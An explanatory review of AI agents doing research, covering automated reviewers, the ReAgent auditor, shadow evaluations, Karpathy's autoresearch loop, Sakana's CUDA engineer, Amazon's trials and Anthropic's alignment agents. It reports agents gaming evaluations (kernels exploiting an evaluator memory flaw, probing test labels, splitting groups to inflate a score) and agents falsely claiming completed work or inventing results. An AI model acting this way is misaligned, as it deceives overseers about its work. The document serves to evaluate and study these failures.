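The first round of revision seems to have helped, since both reviewers accepted more papers. After the second, scores from ScholarPeer kept rising while those from the Stanford reviewer fell slightly, as would be expected if the system had begun to learn what a particular reviewer scores highly.

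Nam and colleagues write that ScientistTwo's papers get higher average ratings than human papers. This is true of ScholarPeer's ratings. The Stanford reviewer rated ScientistTwo's papers slightly higher than the human papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, but clearly lower than those from ICML, which were spotlight papers. Its average rating across all 107 human papers works out at 5.8, compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo's papers, and it would have accepted 88% of the human papers. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system has not reached spotlight quality.

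Both AI reviewers read the manuscript, and the ResearchArena results show how easily a manuscript can mislead the Stanford reviewer. The best evidence of quality comes from nine experienced human reviewers, who compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers. They rated the two groups equal overall, but slightly preferred the human papers' methods and more strongly preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks. The panel was small and the developers organised it, but the result suggests that ScientistTwo writes much better papers than the early pipelines did.

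### ReAgent, an automated auditor

Few groups have time to inspect papers as closely as the Cornell team did. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on theoretical research for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. One response is to have agents do the auditing too, and *Beyond the Text* tests such a system, ReAgent, on real projects.

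ReAgent first turns the paper into a list of claims, each with its datasets, settings and reported results. It searches the repository for the code behind each claim and notes anything missing or different. One agent then plans how to test the claims and another runs the experiments. The second agent may fix a broken file path but may not change the method. ReAgent labels each tested claim as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and keeps the commands and outputs as evidence.

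The developers tested it on 96 AutoSOTA projects. Three of the developers established the correct answers by hand, starting from possible faults that Claude models had suggested. They found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code in 28 projects. The most common inconsistency was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description, followed by leakage of test data or labels.

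ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 flawed projects but also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Its accuracy was 78%, modestly better than the 71% it would have scored by calling every project sound, which would have caught no flaws. Codex, running on the same language model, caught 19 flawed projects and flagged 47 sound ones. The developers also adapted the auditor from the controlled test for hidden flaws. That auditor had been right 74% of the time in the controlled test when given code and logs, but here it flagged 94 of the 96 projects.

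ReAgent was better at judging whether a rerun supported the reported numbers, and got this right for 91% of the projects. It judged both the code and the rerun correctly for 68 projects (71%), compared with 35% for Codex.

The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these it did not match the report. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code. In one project, the report said that estimates of a treatment's effects improved because of information about how likely each person was to receive the treatment. The code ran without trouble but used a different technique.

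The separate label for blocked tests also prevented some false accusations. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could reach only 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. ReAgent therefore recorded the test as blocked.

A project can pass ReAgent's audit and still have a weak baseline or a wrong conclusion, because ReAgent checks only whether the report agrees with the code and the results. The audit also needs a complete set of files, which many projects lack. AutoSOTA had released 188 repositories, but the developers excluded 92 before the test, 79 of them because the data or trained models were unavailable.

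## Shadow evaluations: agents and authors on the same question

Judging whether research made progress requires someone who knows the question well, and the people who know it best have usually just spent months working on it. ReAgent does not attempt this judgment. Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, built a test in which such people do the grading, and published the first results in August 2026. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, and the paper's authors then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

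The method allows open-ended questions, which tasks with an automatic score do not, and it avoids the unreliability of ordinary peer review. The agent also can't look up the authors' findings and can't have learned them in training.

### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personality of language models. A developer can make a model more cheerful by training it further on cheerful text, which changes its weights slightly. The difference between the old and new weights is an adjustment for cheerfulness. The agent had to develop such adjustments and test whether they work independently and can be combined, and whether they affect behaviour the training did not target. This matters for safety because a model's personality can influence, for example, how readily it reward hacks.

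The other question was about models that make predictions from tables. These models read rows with known answers, such as patients with a diagnosis, and predict the answers for new rows without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the model may become less accurate, and nobody will notice until the true diagnoses arrive. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes in harmless ways, such as a switch of units. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

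The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 of model credits and access to graphics processors and the open web. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent could delegate work to subagents, one of which saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it like a conference referee. Agents could also use three outside AI reviewers, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

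People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, asked for clearer prose, and extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted drafts that they themselves judged inadequate.

### The grades

| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
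| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example", though he agreed from experience that those particular signals don't work. The paper also proposed a simpler alarm, which closely resembled two published methods, and described its trigger rule in two different ways. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data (guessing scores 0.5) and beat two leading methods, but it scored only 0.60 on data with real changes.

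David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper. The agent had picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "verbose", and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. It measured traits mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text full of such words, so the measure was partly circular. Africa found one result interesting. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

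### From 42 hours of exploration to five

The agent on the personality project set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to try three methods. It tried the first, got some encouraging results and dropped the other two, so the exploration lasted only five hours. The instructions called for 48 hours before any writing, but a subagent could waive the remaining time if it judged the exploration sufficient.

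The agent set out to show that trained traits carry over to other behaviour. When an early test found no effect, it dropped this claim and used its computing power to repeat the negative result on models of several sizes. The first review gave its draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

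The agent then reported that it had finished, although its own review still rated the work below a weak acceptance. With the extra day, it tested one new method for nine hours. The method failed, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped. It had used just over a third of its model credits. It had answered much of the criticism by adding caveats, and in its final self-review it criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

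The alarm project followed a similar course. The agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, committed to a negative result, and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak rejection. It left 59% of its credits unspent.

### Five types of failure

The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Kirgis and colleagues describe five types of failure:

- Poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings.
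- Uncreative responses to problems. When an experiment failed, they narrowed the claim instead of designing a better test or finding another way to approach the question.
- Poor backtracking. They reran experiments and corrected details, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although each could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.
- Poor awareness of resources. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, yet they rushed the early work and stopped with most of the money unspent.
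- Instruction drift, a gradual loss of track of explicit instructions during a long run. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The study's coauthors disagree about the causes. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

The agents received enough criticism but weighed it poorly. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they mixed serious objections with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the lenient Stanford reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, so its verdicts don't show whether it was judging well or would have rejected any paper.

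### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the scaffold bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed both authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

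Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the orchestrating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft. Owen and Bye, by contrast, report false claims by agents in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made a security mistake by saving an access token in its code repository.

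The numbers in these papers came from real experiments, and the limitations sections were thorough, so an auditor checking for invented results would have found little. The papers failed because the experiments did not support the conclusions, and it took an expert to explain why.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another model review the paper and then restarted the agent.

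The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. It used most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for a large test of its chosen method and only a few hundred dollars for the paper. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. But the agent did record its hypotheses in advance, report a negative result honestly and find a dataset with real changes to test on.

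### How much two papers can prove

Two questions are a small sample, and both came from ambitious projects aimed at a top conference. Agents might do better on more routine research. No one graded a person's six-day attempt at the same questions, so the study can't show how a skilled researcher would have done with the same time and money. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged them to present failed attempts as negative findings.

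The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa noted privately that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comparison an ordinary reviewer couldn't make. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the study's core team, was also an author of the original alarm paper. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are sources of bias, but they probably did not decide the outcome, because a circular measure is a flaw no matter who points it out. The AI reviewer that saw only the PDF also objected to the word lists and the hand-picked traits.

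The scaffold is harder to rule out. *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026), a news story in *Nature*, quotes Cong Lu, one of The AI Scientist's creators. He thinks the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would easily solve some of the problems. A scaffold can enforce a page limit, and it could make an agent test three methods before choosing one. But when the Codex scaffold stopped the agent from quitting early, the agent ran out of money instead. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes in response to a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

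In pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and the writing were much worse. This suggests that some of the failures depend on the model and could shrink as models improve.

### Newer models on similar tests

Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models. The team planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but does not appear to have published those results by early December 2026.

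Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up must include. The topics ranged from plasma physics to quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. On integrity alone, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

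This standard is very strict. One missing log is enough to fail a paper, and 128 of the papers had inadequate files or records. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the individual conditions for a good follow-up, and four of its papers met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 and backtracked too little in 34. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used that schedule to check whether it had finished. The check showed 41 out of 41 complete. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method had missed the scientist's targets and wrote the paper anyway.

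Claude Opus 4.8 falsely claimed in 9 of its 15 papers to have completed work. Its honesty in the shadow evaluations may therefore have depended heavily on the instruction to double-check subagents, and may not carry over to other scaffolds.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested 22 models on 56 projects that physicists drew from their own research. The best configuration passed 46 of its 168 attempts. The leading agents knew enough physics and made few execution errors. Their main weaknesses were loose reasoning and limited expert intuition.

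### Does AI progress need open-ended research?

An agent that can't do open-ended research might still speed up AI development a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that new ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic believes that Claude excels at this work. At each model release, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

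Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It argues that progress would speed up even if this never changed, because each person could direct far more work.

Anthropic also has some evidence that models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, so the figures show that models improved, but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

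Outside evidence also suggests that agents do well when they have a clear target. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the main contribution from the code behind published computer-science papers and had agents write a replacement. To pass, the new code had to meet a target on every measure, including on workloads the agent had not seen. The targets were based on the original code's performance. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its 48 runs, each with a five-hour limit, though there were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

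Some of the solutions were inventive. One task involved looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. The agent running on Muse Wonder 1.0 borrowed a technique for recovering data from failed disks to make the server's replies much shorter. The researchers noticed this only when they read the code, because the technique was not apparent from the score. In all these tasks, though, people had already found the problem, built the surrounding system and decided how to measure success.

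Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect such abilities to bring rapid gains in efficiency but not explosive progress. Both belong to the shadow-evaluation team. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

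1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Speeding up half of the work a hundredfold makes the whole only about twice as fast. Speeding up 95% of it by the same factor makes the whole about 17 times as fast. Anthropic puts the share of work that consists of setting directions in the single digits, so much of the dispute is about the size of *p*. Slow experiments and limited computing power would also lower *p*, even if agents developed excellent judgment.

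Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. A lab could find out by counting how many of the improvements in a recent model came from raising a known score and how many began with a new question or a decision to abandon a failing approach. If nearly all came from raising known scores, poor results in shadow evaluations would be weak evidence about the pace of progress.

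Labs could also check whether their models improve faster for the same computing power as agents take over more of the routine work. If models improved much faster while agents still failed shadow evaluations, that would favour Anthropic's view. If only efficiency and other easily scored abilities improved faster, that would favour Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Further shadow evaluations would be more informative if they included routine questions and if reviewers also graded human papers, without knowing whether a human or an agent had written each paper.

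## Autoresearch: an agent that edits training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a program that gives an agent a much simpler job than open-ended research. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one number goes down. Karpathy (2026) expected the agent to run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

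### Three files and one number

The agent may change anything in `train.py`, about 630 lines of code that define the model and how it learns. It may not edit `prepare.py`, which supplies the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file, `program.md`. Because every run lasts five minutes, the agent can compare a large, slow model with a small, fast one. Results from different computers are not comparable, since a faster processor does more training in the same time.

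The number is validation bits per byte. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a validation text of *B* bytes, the score is

−(1/*B*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(token | earlier text)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the text. A token that the model expected adds little to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair between models that split text differently. A byte is roughly one English letter. At a score of 1, the model gives the correct text an average probability of 50% per byte (as a geometric mean), and lower scores mean higher probabilities.

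### The loop

The instructions amount to this algorithm:

1. Train with the original `train.py` and record the score to beat.
2. Make one change and commit it, which saves a labelled version in the version-control program Git.
3. Train for five minutes, then read the score and the memory use from the output.
4. Add the result to a log.
5. If the score is lower than the best so far, keep the change. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
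6. Go back to step 2, until a person stops the program.

In an early session that Garry's List describes, the first change the agent kept was to the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights. The agent halved it from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. Smaller batches make each adjustment less reliable, but the model can make roughly twice as many in five minutes. The score fell, so the agent kept the change and tested its next idea on top of it.

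A bigger model might need the opposite change. Autoresearch uses a simplified version of the code from nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training complete chatbots. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had doubled the batch size there a month earlier because a 26-layer model learned better that way.

### Results

The agent in that early session ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, describes two further sessions that both started at a score of 0.9979. The score fell to 0.9773 after 89 experiments in one and to 0.9697 after 126 in the other. The longer session began by applying discoveries from the shorter one. Its total improvement was 2.8%, which raises the average probability per byte from 50.1% to 51.1%.

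Karpathy also let a private version work on a 12-layer model for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. When Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes corrected oversights in Karpathy's code, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the model that relates words to each other, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

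Critics objected that software has tuned training settings automatically for years. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the autoresearch task, giving each method three runs of 24 hours of training. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 edited the code and lowered the score from about 0.991 to an average of 0.9770. TPE, a conventional program that adjusted only 14 settings, reached 0.9768. Each method's results varied by about ten times that difference, so the two tied. A hybrid, in which Opus revised some of the suggestions of another conventional program, did best at 0.9739.

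Much of what the agent found was therefore probably ordinary tuning, though the conventional programs needed a person to choose the range of each setting. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, Karpathy agreed that many of the agent's changes adjusted existing settings, but pointed out that it could also rewrite any other part of the code. Newer models may now do better than the conventional programs.

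### Luck and overfitting

A commenter in the same thread noticed that the last "improvement" in the early session was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, which cannot be a better way to train a model. In a later session, the new seed did not help, and neither did gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training, another change kept from the early session.

The loop accepts any change that lowers the score in a single run, so it will keep some changes by luck, just as the best of many equivalent runs looks better than it is. This risk grows as a session goes on. In the logs of AutoSOTA, *Rehearse* (2026) found that 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from noise in many experiments.

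A change kept because of a lucky score also affects later decisions, because it becomes part of the baseline for every later trial. *AutoLR* (2026) calls this the "KEEP ratchet". The loop can then reject real improvements because it compares them with the lucky score. If that score is 0.002 better than the code would average over repeated runs, the loop will usually discard a real improvement of 0.001.

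The agent also judges hundreds of changes on the same validation data, so some of the changes it keeps may help only on that text. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions. When a loop reused 16 questions to judge its changes, its final accuracy on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The effect should be smaller in autoresearch, which uses a large amount of text instead of a few questions, but measuring it requires test data that the agent hasn't used.

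The results on the larger model are good evidence that the 20 changes together helped. Before the changes, Karpathy had trained the 24-layer model seven times and scored it on 22 sets of test questions. The combined scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with an average of 0.257. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269, despite using about 8% less training text. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, this difference is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. The model size and the measure also differed from those the agent had worked with. The results do not show which of the 20 changes mattered.

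Some later projects have stricter rules. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, agents spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, and the human record was 2,990. Repeat runs are needed to confirm a lead of only 2%, and the rules of another Prime Intellect project require the average loss to pass a test of statistical significance.

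### What an auditor can check

Karpathy limited the agent to one file partly so that people could review its changes. A person can read 20 small edits in an afternoon, see the score for each, and rerun any version in five minutes. The log also includes the failures. Few of the paper-writing pipelines leave a record this convenient.

The record can still be wrong. In an experiment O'Reilly describes, a tool that tidies code kept changing one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file. The committed version therefore differed from the one that ran, and the author noticed only after the scores stopped improving.

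The scores also pass through code that the agent controls. `prepare.py` contains the evaluation, but `train.py` calls it and prints the result. A bad edit could make the script print a false score or give the model the text it is supposed to predict. An auditor therefore has to read the changes as well as the log.

The log contains little evidence of why a change works. The note beside the smaller batch size was "more steps", which is a reasonable guess, but the agent did not test it. A researcher could test it by comparing both batch sizes after the same number of steps. Without such tests, it is hard to predict which changes will help a larger model.

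The log also doesn't show how changes interact. The agent tests each change on top of those it has already kept, so an idea that failed early might work later, and one that helped early might no longer help. Testing every combination of 20 changes would take over a million runs, or about ten years at five minutes each. Removing one change at a time, with three seeds for each, would take only five hours and show which ones no longer help. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system from 2025, partly avoids the problem by keeping many promising programs instead of a single best one. Karpathy wants future versions of autoresearch to use many agents in parallel, much like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which share a forum.

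Finally, a lower bits-per-byte score is not enough to make a change worth keeping. The nanochat project rejects improvements that make the code too long or obscure, or that work for only one size of model. Karpathy makes these decisions because the score doesn't measure how simple the code is or whether a change works at other model sizes.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The same loop can improve any code whose speed a computer can measure. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on the company's template software, which fills web pages with data. Willison reports in *Shopify/liquid* that the software became 53% faster after about 120 experiments. The agent had to run the software's test suite each time, because a change that speeds up the code can also make its output wrong.

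Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, had discovered this problem a year earlier. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes CUDA kernels (small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors). Language models wrote many versions of each kernel. An evaluator checked each version's output against the correct answer and timed it, and the system built on the best versions. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard software. The median speedup was 1.52 times across the 186 tasks, out of 250, that the system improved.

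*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers could not confirm the claimed speedups. Within days, Sakana AI posted a correction, which *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. The company credited a reader who had tested the kernels with showing that the system had found a way to "cheat". Some kernels had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

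Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such trick. The evaluator computes the correct answer before running the new kernel. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator may read its output from memory that still holds the correct answer. The kernel then passes, and it is extremely fast because it has done no work. A search for speed will favour such programs.

Locking the evaluator's files would not have prevented this, because the kernel could exploit the memory without editing them. The largest speedups needed the closest inspection, and the outside testers could inspect the kernels because Sakana AI had published them.

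### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Amazon's book-recommendation team tried the loop on a much larger scale. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks with two systems. One finds similar books, and each of its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The other sorts books into groups, and its experiments took less than an hour.

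For the first system, the team took a book that a customer had bought and checked whether the six most similar books included the customer's next purchase.

| Set-up | Best success rate | Compared with hand-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of work by engineers | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Agent changing only settings and model design | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Agent rewriting the training code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
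| The same, with a second agent to fix bugs before each run | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| The same, with a third agent to suggest new directions | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The final figure of 6.90% came from the best of 11 shopping dates. The average of 6.18% is a fairer estimate and still a large gain, at 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. The table is weaker evidence for the value of each extra agent, because the team added agents one after another during the project and the later set-ups also benefited from earlier discoveries.

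The agents wasted a lot of time. One bug left all but one processor idle for over ten hours. In the book-sorting project, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator timed out, until a person stepped in. An agent also tested a training length of 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failure not to be repeated.

The most serious problem was in the book-sorting system's score, which measured how similar the books in each group were. An agent found it could raise the score by making more and smaller groups, including some with only one book, which customers can't browse. This happened even though the evaluator was working correctly and the agent couldn't edit it. The team added limits and two further criteria, one for genre and one for group size, but none of the 15 runs met all three criteria. Chandran and colleagues concluded that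 the goals conflicted, and a person designed a separate step to handle the conflict.

One agent made an addition that nobody had asked for and that the main score did not reward. Only about 17% of the books had the purchase data that the first system needed, and the hand-tuned version left out the rest. While working on something else, the agent found this gap and added a way to place the missing books using their text.

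All these results come from past data. Amazon had begun trials with customers but had not reported the results, so it is unclear whether the changes improved recommendations. The team's estimate that the agents saved eight weeks of engineers' work is also hard to interpret, because it includes the agents' wasted runs.

### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic's test of code speedups uses the same kind of loop, with fixed correctness checks. Claude's speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. Because the starting code stays the same, the rise is good evidence that the models improved at this task. Claude's result is also far above the human one, although Anthropic gives no figure for a person who works for more than eight hours.

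Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun made its training code 31 times as fast between May 2024 and March 2026. Karpathy's agent saved 11%, starting from code that its author had already tuned.

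## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has run score-driven loops on AI safety as well as on code. In two 2026 studies, its agents worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In the April study, they looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and in the August one they tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour.

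Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They want agents to take over well-defined problems so that researchers can spend more time on the vaguer questions that most need human judgment. Another reason to use agents is that AI models already help develop their successors, and safety research could fall behind if agents speed up only that development.

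### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise models that are much smarter than they are. Researchers can't yet experiment on that directly, so in 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor. As EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes the procedure, researchers train the small model on a task and have it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then train a larger model on those labels. They also train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels to find the ceiling, which is how well the larger model could have done.

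The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap, for a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse. In this example, each percentage point of accuracy raises the PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 65%, each point would raise it by 0.2, so small differences in accuracy can look large when the gap is narrow.

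In the April study's main task, the models read two chatbot replies and predicted which one people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion.

### Nine agents for five days

The team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces and shared access to a forum, a code store, and a server that scored their predictions. The workspaces contained no correct labels, so the agents tested each method by submitting its predictions to the server, which they could do any number of times.

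Each agent also got a different and deliberately vague starting direction. One was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much each training example counts. Without such directions, nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their best score was much lower. Giving agents a fixed sequence of steps hurt their results, because agents without one would first use a little compute to test an idea's premise.

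For the human baseline, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing. With the invented accuracies above, a PGR of 0.23 would put the strong model at 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would put it at 79.4%.

The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. They could invent methods, while the researchers tuned published ones, and the agents' 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week. The agents could also check any number of attempts against the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

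### How the methods work

The write-up includes case studies of five methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93, but not of the method that scored 0.97. All five methods are meant to identify which of the teacher's labels to trust.

One simple method, which scored 0.68, trains the strong model first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all the examples with a lower learning rate. Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's own representation of the data, in which similar examples should have similar labels. Wen and colleagues call this second method "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it.

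A method that scored 0.78 corrects the teacher's labels. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference, which counts for more where the teacher is unreliable. After training on the corrected labels, the strong model makes new predictions, which the method uses to correct the labels again.

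The method that scored 0.93 searches the strong model's internal representations, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. Training examples count for more where this pattern agrees with the teacher. After a short round of training, the method tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that make the model more confident and more consistent in preferring the same reply whichever one comes first. The method repeats this with 16 random seeds and combines the results.

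### What the headline result leaves out

The team tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on code. This second method relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. The 0.94 is better evidence of how well the best method works than its original 0.97, because the agents had developed the method on other data.

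A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The team applied one method using Anthropic's own training systems, and it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one that scored 0.78. They suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B. The trial tested only one method and one simple way of scoring preferences, so it provides little evidence either way about large models.

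People also made many of the choices that allowed the agents to succeed. They picked a problem with a single objective score, which Anthropic describes as "unusually well-suited to automation". They selected two models with a wide gap between them, removed patterns from the data that the agents could have exploited, and wrote the starting directions.

Even so, the agents found ways to cheat. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher altogether. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained with many random seeds, kept whichever model had the best test score, and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out some of the correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

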